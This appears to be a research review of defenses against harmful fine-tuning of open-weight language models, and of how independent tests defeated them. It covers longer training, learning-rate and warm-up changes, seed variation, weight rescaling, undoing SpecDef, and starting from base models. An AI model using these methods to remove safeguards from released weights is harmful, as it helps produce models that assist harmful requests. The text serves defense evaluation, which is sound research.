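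CRL provides a cleaner comparison. It trains the model to represent all harmful prompts similarly, so that the model cannot give a detailed answer to any one of them. Hossain and colleagues attacked a CRL-defended version of Llama 3 8B Instruct published by the method's inventors. After fine-tuning on harmless book text (p = 0), the defended model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, so CRL gave some protection against accidental damage. Under the malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85, so it gave no protection against deliberate attacks. The harmless and harmful fine-tuning attacks used the same number of examples and the same ranges of steps and learning rates, so a larger training budget cannot easily explain the difference.

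### BECON's two components

Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON on both mixed and purely harmful data. The method builds on earlier work that tried to slow harmful fine-tuning by changing the curvature of the harmful loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. If the loss curves sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another, the learning rate has to be small enough for the sharp direction, and progress in the flat one is then slow. The condition number measures this imbalance:

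κ = σ_max / σ_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures. For a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable learning rate, the squared distance to the lowest point after t steps of gradient descent is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times what it was at the start. After 100 steps, that factor is about 0.00003 if κ is 10 and 0.99 if κ is 10,000.

This is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, however. A large κ removes the guarantee that the attack will be fast, but it does not force the attack to be slow. Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived a lower limit on how far the harmful loss remains above its minimum. For small learning rates, it is

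(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ × (starting gap) − (η/2)(1 − σ_min η/2) Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ ‖gᵢ‖²

after t + 1 steps, where gᵢ is the harmful gradient at step i. A large κ keeps the first term from shrinking, and small gradients keep the subtracted term small, so a defender wants both. The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. Fine-tuning a language model with AdamW satisfies neither assumption, so the result motivates the method but guarantees nothing about real attacks.

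BECON's safety training minimizes

L_align + λ₁ L_plateau + λ₂ minₖ ‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ maxₖ ‖gₖ‖²

L_align is the usual loss on refusals. L_plateau is close to Booster's penalty on how much one simulated harmful step reduces the harmful loss, but it gives more weight to the examples whose loss falls most. The goal is to reach a region where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat, so that an attacker's first steps barely reduce it.

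The last two terms change the curvature. Computing the true curvature of a large model is impractical, so BECON divides each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient, ‖gₖ‖², as a stand-in. Training makes the smallest of these values smaller and the largest larger, which should raise κ. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on one small part of Qwen3 0.6B and found that κ increased during training.

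The contribution of each component varied by task. With school mathematics at p = 0.2, the undefended Llama 2 7B had a harmful score of 23.94. The curvature terms alone lowered it to 20.13, the plateau term alone to 10.40, and both together to 3.72. With film reviews, the curvature terms accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the score from 36.29 to 12.49, while the full method lowered it to 11.16.

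### BECON on mixed and purely harmful data

The purely harmful runs also used Llama 2 7B, LoRA and BeaverTails. The table compares their results with those from the mathematics mixture for three defenses. The mixture results are averages over three random seeds, while the purely harmful results come from one seed.

| Defense | p = 0.2, 20 epochs | p = 1, 5 epochs | p = 1, 10 epochs | p = 1, 20 epochs | p = 1, 100 epochs |
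|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 23.60 | 1.57 | 8.30 | 30.04 | 59.37 |
| Booster | 9.06 | 1.43 | 2.58 | 24.32 | 51.93 |
| BECON | 3.72 | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 52.50 |

Longer training alone raised BECON's score from 1.00 to 52.50, so the effect of the ratio of harmful data is better judged by comparing the two 20-epoch columns. When the data went from 20 percent harmful to entirely harmful, BECON's score rose from 3.72 to 27.47, or to 25.55 when Nguyen and colleagues averaged three seeds. A developer who had seen only the mixed result would have badly underestimated the damage from entirely harmful data.

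The ranking also changed. On the mixture (p = 0.2), BECON's score was less than half of Booster's, where lower is better. On purely harmful data, Booster did slightly better at every training length shown except 5 epochs.

However, the comparison at 20 epochs does not hold the amount of harmful training constant. The mixed dataset contained 200 harmful examples, so the model had 4,000 exposures to harmful examples in 20 epochs. If the purely harmful dataset had 1,000 examples, the same total as the mixed one, the model had 20,000 such exposures in 20 epochs and 5,000 in 5 epochs. The 5-epoch run would then be the closer match, and all three defenses scored lower on it than on the mixture.

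That would mean the benign examples gave no protection beyond reducing the number of harmful ones. The 20-epoch mixed run may even have done more damage because it lasted four times as long, and AdamW takes steps of roughly the same size however diluted the harmful gradient is. This reading depends on the assumed dataset size, but it is consistent with another test by Nguyen and colleagues. They fine-tuned all of the BECON model's weights on 100 harmful examples alone, and after 5 epochs the harmful score was only 5.87.

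A low score on a short attack is also weak evidence that a defense works. Vaccine had no measurable benefit at p = 0.2, where the undefended model scored 23.94, yet the model defended with Vaccine scored only 1.57 after 5 epochs of purely harmful training. A model with only ordinary safety training might have scored that low too. The purely harmful runs did not include an undefended model, so we cannot tell how much protection any of the three defenses added.

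These results support the argument for a separate test but suggest that the attack budget matters more than the harmful ratio. BECON can withstand purely harmful data when the attacker trains briefly and gently, but it fails when the attacker trains longer or more aggressively, as anyone who holds the weights can.

### What a clean test would need

A researcher cannot vary the harmful ratio while keeping everything else the same. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples and p = 0.2. Raising p to 1 while keeping the dataset at 1,000 examples increases the number of harmful examples from 200 to 1,000. If the number of harmful examples stays at 200 instead, the dataset shrinks to 200 examples, and the same number of epochs takes a fifth as many steps.

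A convincing study would therefore run both series from low ratios to p = 1 and attack an undefended model in the same way. The defense would have to be entirely in the weights, and the attacker would choose the best learning rate at each ratio. There may be no published study that does all this.

Existing studies partly address this question. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed and varied the harmful fraction p from 0.1 to 0.9. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* reports that its scheduler consistently gave harmful examples lower weights than benign ones at harmful fractions from 0.2 to 0.9. Both methods work only if a provider runs them, so these results do not apply to models whose weights have been released.

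### Whether robustness at p = 1 carries over to mixtures

A model that resists purely harmful data could still be vulnerable to mixed data, so developers who test only on the former could miss this weakness. SEAM, for example, trains the model so that its harmful and benign gradients point in opposite directions, which means that learning harmful answers ruins the model's other abilities. Benign examples in the attacker's dataset counteract this damage because they keep training those abilities.

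Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on mixtures of harmful BeaverTails examples and everyday Alpaca instructions. The table compares the result at p = 0.2 with the result of the purely harmful attack at the same learning rate, 5×10⁻⁵.

| | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 50.8 |
| p = 1 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |

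The undefended model became about equally harmful in both cases. SEAM kept the harmful score low in both, but the score was three times as high on the mixture, just below the threshold of 10 that Wang and colleagues use for a compromised model. The mixture also left the SEAM model's capability almost exactly where it had been before the attack (50.9), so the trap had no visible effect at p = 0.2. The model's remaining resistance to learning harmful answers protected it.

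This is good news for an honest customer whose data contains some harmful examples, since the model survives. It also means that the p = 0.2 result says little about self-destruction, and a different mixture might avoid the trap while teaching more harmful behavior. The two-weight example from the discussion of SEAM shows where to look. If the harmful and benign gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −c, a small step on a mixture lowers both losses when

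c / (1 + c) < p < 1 / (1 + c)

If p is below this range, the benign gradient dominates and the harmful loss rises. Above it, the harmful gradient dominates and the benign loss rises, the effect SEAM relies on. With c = 0.5, both losses fall for any p between one-third and two-thirds. With c = 0.96, as in the earlier example, the range is only 0.49 to 0.51. The range disappears only if the gradients are exactly opposite.

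Real gradients differ in length and change during training, so we can't use these numbers to predict where SEAM would fail. But they suggest that p = 1 is not necessarily the worst case for a self-destruction defense, and that testing only at p = 1 and at ratios up to 0.2 could miss the mixtures where the defense is weakest. A proper evaluation would include ratios around one-half.

The other way a defense can pass at p = 1 and still be useless to a fine-tuning service is by making the model impossible to fine-tune. Such a model would resist every harmful dataset and be safe to release, but a customer who uploaded 1,000 mathematics problems would get back an unchanged model.

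No current defense is that extreme, but some trade usefulness for resistance. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR-defended version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that TAR's inventors had published. After the malicious attacks, it refused 38 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 10 percent for the undefended model, and its worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower. But before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only 18 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

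Part of that gap arose because the TAR model often wrote out an answer instead of giving its letter. When Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, accuracy rose to 24 percent, but the loss was still large. A developer might accept it to get more durable refusals, but a provider whose customers expect a capable model probably would not.

### Can results at low ratios predict p = 1?

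One objection is that harmfulness should change smoothly with p, so a developer could measure it at a few low ratios and extrapolate. Smoothness is reasonable to assume if the training procedure is fixed, since a slightly different mixture gives a slightly different average gradient. If a defense in the weights held at p = 0.95, it would be surprising if the same procedure broke it at p = 1.

But even if the harmful score rises smoothly with p, it may not rise linearly. For an undefended Llama 3 8B, *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports harmful scores of 2.2, 16.2, 57.3 and 71.3 at p = 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with 1,000 examples and school mathematics as the benign task. For each percentage point of harmful data, the score rose by 1.4 points over the first interval, 2.1 over the second and 0.7 over the third. Extrapolating linearly from the results at 0.1 and 0.3 gives 98.4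 at p = 0.5, which is 27 points too high.

Extrapolation is even less reliable for a defended model, because a good defense keeps the early part of the curve flat. BECON's harmful score on the mathematics mixtures was 1.86 at p = 0, 2.20 at p = 0.1, 3.72 at p = 0.2 and 7.06 at p = 0.25. A line through the first two points predicts about 5 at p = 1, while a line through the last two predicts about 57. After 20 epochs on purely harmful data, the score was between 25 and 28. A developer could not have determined from the low-ratio results which prediction to trust.

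The larger problem is that an attacker who holds the weights can change more than p. A curve measured with 20 epochs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ describes only that procedure, so even a perfect extrapolation to p = 1 would not show what happens if the attacker trains for 100 epochs or raises the learning rate. In Nguyen and colleagues' purely harmful runs, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ increased BECON's harmful score from 1.00 to 34.33.

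### If no defense can stop an unlimited attacker

A different objection is that the requirement for released weights is impossible to meet, because an attacker with unlimited data and computing power can undo any of the developer's training. Every defense would then fail, and testing would be pointless. Results so far give this objection some support. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) notes that the papers proposing newer alternatives to RepNoise and TAR all describe defenses that harmful fine-tuning can defeat. Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

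Requiring a defense to stop an unlimited attacker would be pointless, because such an attacker could train a new model from scratch. Real attackers have limited money, skill and patience, so a defense can be useful if it makes the attack difficult enough. The sensible measure of a defense is how much more of these an attacker needs to get a model that is both harmful and capable.

Whether robustness to mixed data implies robustness to fully malicious data depends partly on how much training an attack needs on the defended model compared with the undefended one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports training steps alongside harmfulness, and distinguishes fluent harmful answers from broken text that a classifier can mislabel as harmful.

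The comparison should use the successful attack that needs the least compute on each model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, BECON's harmful score took between 10 and 20 epochs to pass 10. The run at 5×10⁻⁵ scored 34.33 and apparently lasted only 5 epochs, since the two sets of runs share the same result at 10⁻⁵ and 5 epochs. An attacker could avoid most of the delay seen at 10⁻⁵ by raising the learning rate, which takes no extra compute. Counting steps at a learning rate the defender chose would overstate the protection.

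The attacker can also start from another model. Developers often publish the base model alongside the safety-trained version, and it has no refusal training for the attacker to remove. If the undefended safety-trained model is the attacker's cheapest starting point, then defending it adds

min(C_defended, C_base, C_other) − C_undefended

to the cost of the attack. Each C is the lowest cost of reaching the same level of harmfulness and capability from that starting point, and C_other covers models from other developers. Suppose the attack costs $1 on the undefended model, $100 on the defended one and $10 on the base model. The defense then adds $9 to the cost, because nobody would pay $100 when the base model is available for $10.

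Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could realistically start from the base model instead of the safety-trained one. After the malicious attacks, the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B both refused about 10 percent of harmful requests, and the judge rated their answers almost equally specific and convincing. Qwen3 4B Base became somewhat more harmful than its safety-trained counterpart, with an average score of 0.84 compared with 0.76. These figures only describe the models after the attacks, so a proper comparison would also record how much training each model needed.

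A base model does need some training before it is useful to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues read ten of Llama 3 8B Base's responses to harmful prompts and found that six continued the prompt without answering it. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, three still did, while the attacked Instruct version answered all ten directly. But the examples that remove refusals also teach a base model to answer questions, so the attacker would not need two separate rounds of training.

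A developer who defends the safety-trained model but also publishes an undefended base model may therefore gain very little. The developer would have to defend both models or withhold the base model. Even then, C_other limits how much the defense can add, and that limit falls whenever someone else releases an undefended model of similar ability.

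## How defenses have been tested on fully malicious data, and what the tests found

To measure how much harder a defense makes an attack, researchers have to attack it at p = 1, for long enough and with enough different settings to find the easiest attack that works. Papers that introduce defenses vary widely in how thoroughly they do this. When independent researchers repeated or extended the tests, most of the defenses did much worse than in the original papers.

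### Test conditions in the original papers

The table shows how twelve defenses were tested by their developers. "Provider" means the simulated attacker could choose only the data. "Attacker" means the developers also varied the training settings, as someone with the weights could. The last column lists what they measured after the attack besides harmfulness.

| Defense | Highest p | Longest attack | Who sets the training | Performance after the attack |
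|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster (2024) | 0.2 | 2,500 examples, 20 epochs | Provider | Task accuracy |
| Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning (2024) | 0.3 | 3,000 examples, 4 epochs | Provider | Helpfulness |
| RepNoise (2024) | 1 | 10,000 examples | Attacker, three learning rates | None, only capability before the attack |
| TAR (2024) | 1 (text on restricted knowledge) | 1,000 steps or more | Attacker, up to 26 attacks | None, only capability before the attack |
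| Bayesian Data Scheduler (2025) | 1 | 2,000 examples | Provider | Task accuracy |
| SEAM (2025) | 1 | 50,000 steps | Attacker, several learning rates | General capability |
| GradShield (2026) | 0.9 | 1,000 examples | Provider | Quality of summaries |
| Antibody (2026) | 0.25 | 100 epochs | Provider | Task accuracy |
| PATCHER (2026) | 0.2 | 2,000 steps | Attacker, several optimizers and learning rates | Task accuracy |
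| BECON (2026) | 1 | 100 epochs | Both | Task accuracy, on mixtures |
| SpecDef (2026) | 1 | Until success or collapse | Attacker, five learning rates | Perplexity |
| VaccineBooster (2026) | 1 | 500 examples, 1 epoch | One fixed setting | None |

Seven of the twelve defenses faced an attack at p = 1, so the complaint that researchers rarely test on fully malicious data is too broad. The twelve are not a random sample, so the exact proportion means little. The complaint fits defenses built for fine-tuning services better. In their developers' tests, Booster, Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning, GradShield and Antibody faced only attacks below p = 1, and three of them faced none above 0.3. PATCHER is the only defense for released weights whose developers also stopped below p = 1.

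Testing only on partially malicious data is reasonable for a defense that only a provider can apply, since the provider can refuse a wholly harmful upload. It is harder to justify for Booster, because the whole defense is in the weights and a developer might publish them. *Antibody* itself warns that defenses of this kind may fail under many training steps or a high learning rate.

Few papers report general capability after the attack. SEAM does, but most of the others measured only harmfulness, or harmfulness and task accuracy.

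Testing has improved most in how widely researchers search for a successful attack. RepNoise already used wholly harmful data in 2024, but it tested only three learning rates, with no random variation between runs. In 2026, SpecDef tested five learning rates with three random seeds each and counted the steps each attack took to succeed. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples.) TamperBench searches more widely still, with 40 trials per attack.

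The evaluation of VaccineBooster shows that an attack at p = 1 can still be a weak test. Akram and colleagues introduced this defense in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combining Vaccine's perturbed embeddings with Booster's simulated harmful step. They designed it for mixed uploads, but their attack was a single epoch of fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples and no benign ones. They acknowledge that they did not test it on mixed uploads.

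The experiment compared VaccineBooster with Vaccine and Booster on ten harmful prompts. All three models refused every prompt before the attack. Afterward, the Booster model refused five, the Vaccine model three and the VaccineBooster model two. Even if two models were equally likely to refuse, a gap as large as five to two would occur by chance about a third of the time. A second run of VaccineBooster with the same settings gave four refusals. The researchers did not attack an undefended model for comparison, so nobody can tell whether any of the three defenses helped.

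After the attack, the Booster model refused half as often, yet its keyword-based harm score fell from 27 to 19. Some phrases in ordinary refusals match the list of harmful terms, so a proper refusal can score worse than a harmful answer. Akram and colleagues point this out and rely on a moderation model instead.

### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the defended models that the developers had published. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed the defenses could resist.

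In their first test of RepNoise, Qi and colleagues changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them with a different seed for each of five runs per attack. The original code always used the same order and always chose the most probable next token, so repeating an attack gave the same result. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as the undefended Llama 2-Chat 7B after the same attack. The published result fell within the range of the new ones, so it was accurate for a single run, but it did not represent what an attacker could achieve.

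TAR failed in the same way. The version Qi and colleagues tested was meant to keep Llama 3 8B Instruct from regaining biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Before the attacks, it scored about 25 percent on the biology questions in WMDP, roughly what guessing would give. The original TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent, close to the original Llama model's accuracy.

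The choice of training code also affected the results. Both original papers used custom code, which Qi and colleagues replaced with Hugging Face's widely used trainer. With the same model, data and settings, the attacks on RepNoise then succeeded consistently, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The custom code and the Hugging Face trainer differed only in details, such as which tokens counted toward the loss.

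A small change in the learning-rate schedule defeated TAR, and the reason casts doubt on how the defense works. In the first few steps of an attack, the TAR model's gradients are extremely large and its loss jumps. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damage the model before it can learn anything. Many training runs avoid such damage with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. The original TAR tests included a warm-up of 30 steps, and Qi and colleagues extended it to 100 and then let the rate decline. With a target rate of 2×10⁻⁵, the learning rate at the tenth step is

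- 2×10⁻⁵ with no warm-up
- about 6.7×10⁻⁶ with a 30-step warm-up
- 2×10⁻⁶ with a 100-step warm-up

The longer warm-up prevented most of the jump, and the attack became reliable. TAR's resistance may therefore have depended largely on this jump at the start of training, which anyone who regularly trains models knows how to reduce.

The summary statistics in the original paper hid another failure. Its developers had already found that LoRA largely broke TAR, but their main table averaged over all the attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of the 28 attacks on the biology version used one dataset with different settings. (They describe a version of the paper that claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps against 28 attacks, a stronger claim than the hundreds of steps and up to 26 attacks mentioned earlier.)

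Two defenses also failed when the training data was entirely harmless (p = 0). Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its restricted biology knowledge when Qi and colleagues trained it on the text that its developers had wanted it to remember. Neither dataset should have taught the missing material, so the models had probably never lost it. This is direct evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information. A higher p also does not always mean a stronger attack on a defended model, because a defense that holds in one test at p = 1 can fail at p = 0.

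TAR's low starting score also depended partly on how the model was tested. An earlier version of the defended model scored near 25 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the model's full answers, it scored above 45 percent before any attack. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

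These tests covered only two defenses, and for TAR they left out the version that protects refusals because its reported benefit was marginal. Qi and colleagues say such defenses may still make an attack harder in some cases. They refute the stronger claim that the defenses reliably withstand the attacks in the original papers.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether an attacker can overcome a defense just by training for longer, without finding a better schedule or trainer. They kept one attack fixed and let it run.

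Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four models: Llama 2-Chat 7B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Zephyr 7B. The defenses were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. VAA runs a trial attack to find which safety examples the model forgets most easily, then emphasizes whichever group of examples the model is handling worse. SAM-unlearning trains a model to forget specified material so that it stays forgotten even when the model's weights shift slightly. Its developers built it to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful answers.

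The attack trained each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails for three epochs, or 3,375 steps of eight examples. That is 27,000 exposures to harmful examples, more than five times as many as in Booster's own largest test. The researchers tested six defenses on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs, and also did 12 undefended runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with a StrongREJECT judge on 1,000 new prompts and capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

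Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defenses than this count, which includes increases as small as 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. Most defenses did not delay the attack much either, since harmfulness usually rose during the first epoch, at the same point in training as in the undefended model.

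The other models varied more. The table gives four results at the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴.

| Defense and model | Final harmfulness | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The Vaccine model became both more harmful and more capable, which is what an attacker wants. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse under attack, but Zephyr with CTRAP lost only about 13 percent of its accuracy while becoming very harmful. That loss is slightly over TamperBench's limit of 10 percent, but many attackers would accept it.

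VAA reduced Qwen3's capability nearly to the level of guessing. The model's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 earlier in the run and then declined. An attacker who saves checkpoints can return to an earlier one, so the final score understates how harmful a model the attack could produce. The model at its peak would be useful to an attacker only if it was still capable at that point, so a test should track harmfulness and capability throughout the run.

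VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model was much weaker even before the attack, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. A developer would find that 36 percent loss hard to accept. This weakness may also explain part of the low harmfulness, because the StrongREJECT judge gives low scores to answers that aren't useful.

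Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one seed, a serious weakness because the choice of seed strongly affected the results for RepNoise and TAR. Other seeds could change individual results but are unlikely to reverse a pattern that appeared in every run. The researchers also used the 600 capability questions to choose settings for four of the defenses, so the starting capability scores may be slightly too high. All the attacks used data from BeaverTails, and the six defenses did not include RepNoise, TAR or SEAM.

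The experiment kept the harmful ratio p at 1 throughout, so it isolates the effect of longer training and doesn't measure the effect of the ratio. It also can't show that VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack, because the researchers chose to stop at three epochs and a real attacker could continue.

### Attacks that differ from the simulation

A real attack can differ from a developer's simulated attack in ways other than longer training. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately changed the data, the learning rate and the starting weights. Most of their experiments used image models, where the "harm" was imitating a named artist's style or learning to recognize restricted categories of image.

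They measured protection as the percentage by which a defense lowers the attacked model's performance:

protection = 100 × (U_undefended − U_defended) / U_undefended

U is how well the model performs the unwanted task after the attack. If the undefended model reaches a similarity of 0.80 to an artist's work and the defended one reaches 0.60, protection is 25. Negative protection means the defended model learned the style better than the undefended one.

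The table shows two defenses, IMMA and CLAMP, against attempts to make Stable Diffusion imitate the painter Thomas Kinkade.

| Attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original tests | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Different images and descriptions, with slightly altered pixels | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Weights rescaled before training | 4.8 | 7.0 |

Results for the other four artists followed the same pattern, though sometimes less strongly. With the higher learning rate, CLAMP still gave 23.8 points of protection for Kelly McKernan's style, down from 37.2. The average protection from MIMA, a defense that covers several artists at once, fell from 20.8 to −5.3 when the learning rate rose.

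Rescaling the weights works because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, which multiplies it by 6 overall. Weights of 20 and 0.3 would give the same result. But adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the overall multiplier from 6 to 6.2 in the original model and from 6 to 8 in the rescaled one. The released model and its rescaled copy give identical outputs but respond very differently to the same training step, so a developer who tests only the weights as released will miss this difference.

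Li and colleagues also let the defender adapt by building IMMA with five descriptions of each artist's work instead of one. It still gave only 4 to 13 points of protection when the attacker described the style without naming the artist. Building a defense with the attacker's learning rate did not restore its protection either. Adding more variety to the simulated attacks may therefore help less than it sounds, though these tests used simple forms of variety.

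Their language-model results cover only CLAMP, on three models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the defended models gave harmful answers to less than 5 percent of test requests. The rate was 60 to 82 percent when the researchers optimized the wording of the requests in the fine-tuning data.

For one of these models, CLAMP looked effective in the first test because the attack was weak. The defended model's harmful rate was 1.24 percent, with a reported protection of 79.6. By the formula above, the undefended model's rate must have been only about 6 percent, so the ordinary attack had barely worked even without a defense. With the optimized data, the undefended model's rate reached 58 percent and the defended model's reached 60 percent.

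The image results may not carry over to large language models in detail. But in an experiment on language models, PATCHER also became less effective when the attacker raised the learning rate or changed the optimizer. Overfitting to the simulated attacker appears to be a general problem for this kind of defense.

### A limit on slowing the attack

None of these experiments rules out a better defense, but *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* gives a mathematical argument that one large class of defenses, those that work by making training converge slowly, cannot stop a knowledgeable attacker.

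The paper first re-tested earlier defenses by training models at different learning rates on biology knowledge relevant to weapons. The table shows the average number of steps the attack took to reach 60 percent accuracy on the biology part of WMDP.

| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 (47% accuracy) | 30 | 33 |
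| TAR | Not within 510 (31% accuracy) | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance* (filtered training data) | Not tested | Not within 510 (48% accuracy) | 126 |

TAR seems to work very well at the lowest learning rate, but at the highest it delays the attack by only 56 steps. The model trained on filtered data resisted the attack longest, though for far fewer than the 10,000 steps its developers reported. The two tests were not identical, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The filtered model is also a different model from Llama 3.1, so the table does not show exactly how much filtering slowed the attack.

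Like BECON, the paper relies on sharp curvature to force an attacker to use a low learning rate. In ordinary gradient descent, if the largest curvature is L, learning rates above about 2/L make the weights overshoot further with each step until training diverges. Optimizers such as AdamW behave somewhat differently, but very high curvature can also make them diverge.

The paper's own defense, SpecDef, deliberately creates such curvature without any training. It takes a few of the model's weight matrices and multiplies their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input, by a huge factor α. It then inserts a layer after each matrix to cancel the effect. For a single weight of 3 and α = 10,000, the model multiplies by 30,000 and then by 0.0001. The output is the same, but a tiny change to the second weight now changes it enormously. Li and colleagues also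 rescaled weights without changing the output, but did so to weaken defenses.

With α = 1,000,000, every harmful fine-tuning run on Llama 3.1 8B diverged within about ten steps, across all five learning rates and three seeds. A run counted as diverged if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

Smaller values of α could help the attacker. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the attack took 293 steps on the model without SpecDef, but only 33 with α = 1,000. The average harmfulness score was 0.67, and scores varied so little that all three runs must have passed the target of 0.60. Perplexity doubled in at least one of them, but a model whose perplexity has doubled may still write readable text, so someone would have to read the answers before counting that run as a success for the defense.

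At α = 10,000 and a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, average harmfulness was 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.43. Three runs could produce those figures if one scored about 0.78 and the other two almost zero. In that case, the defense would look fairly good on average, but an attacker would keep the harmful model.

Even a large α does not stop an attacker who understands the method. The attacker can most easily undo the defense by merging each altered layer with the one that cancels it. A cleverer defender might disguise the changes, so the paper examines whether any defense of this type could keep an attacker from undoing it.

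According to one theorem, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit if the data and the other parts of the network are mathematically well behaved. A defender who wants to slow fine-tuning without limit therefore has to give those matrices large singular values.

The other theorem gives the cost of removing them. If a network has n layers and its largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce that value to

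M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n layers. The idea is to spread one large multiplication over several smaller ones. In place of a layer that multiplies by 1,000,000, the attacker can use three that each multiply by 100. For a network with 32 layers, that means at most 64 extra ones.

This heavily favors the attacker. The defender can increase the multiplier α with almost no effort, but the number of layers the attacker needs in place of each original one grows only with the logarithm of α. Squaring α from 10⁶ to 10¹², for example, raises that number from three to six.

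In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with SpecDef applied to one layer, adding three layers was enough to overcome α = 10⁹, after which the attack succeeded in 30 steps. Undoing SpecDef in every layer took more resources. For a model with 360 million parameters and α = 10⁷, the attacker needed a model ten times as large as the defended one, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These requirements might deter a casual attacker with a large model, but they are trivial compared with those of training a new one.

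The paper proves that an attacker can lower the singular values, which removes the obstacle to fast training but does not guarantee it. The evidence that training is then fast comes from the experiments. The result also does not cover every defense. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge still has to acquire it, however fast the optimizer moves, and SEAM aims to make successful harmful training destructive rather than slow. The paper claims that its argument covers any method that works by lengthening harmful training, and that defenses which flatten the loss are even easier to defeat.

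SpecDef could still help prevent accidental training on harmful data, since a developer who doesn't know an archive is contaminated would not rebuild the network to make the training work. But SpecDef also blocks training on harmless data, so an honest developer could not adapt the model.

### What a robustness claim should state

A claim that a defense "resists harmful fine-tuning" means little unless it states the conditions under which it holds. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers can make a similarly limited claim about a defense if they state the limits. The table lists what they should report and a result that shows why.

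| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Harmful ratios tested, from 0 to 1 | Harmless data broke RepNoise, and BECON did much worse at p = 1 than at p = 0.2. |
| Distinct harmful examples and training steps | All six defenses on Llama 3.1 ended level with the undefended model after three epochs on 9,000 examples. |
| The settings searched, and the worst result among them | TAR withstood 510 steps at one learning rate and failed after 66 at another. |
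| The number of seeds | Five runs of the same attack were enough to defeat RepNoise and TAR. |
| Kinds of harm and sources of data left out of the defense | PATCHER gave almost no protection on AdvBench when the harmful examples came from Toxic-DPO. |
| General capability throughout the attack | VAA on Qwen3 was most harmful before the end of the run, when its capability had nearly collapsed. |
| Fluency of the answers | Some SpecDef runs had high harmfulness scores even though perplexity had doubled. |
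| An undefended model attacked in the same way | The ordinary attack on CLAMP barely worked on a model without the defense. |

Researchers should search for the best attack settings separately on the undefended and defended models. If they tune the attack only on the undefended model, they may miss the settings that work best on the defended one, as happened with TAR and the longer warm-up. If the attack fails on the undefended model, they need a stronger attack to evaluate the defense.

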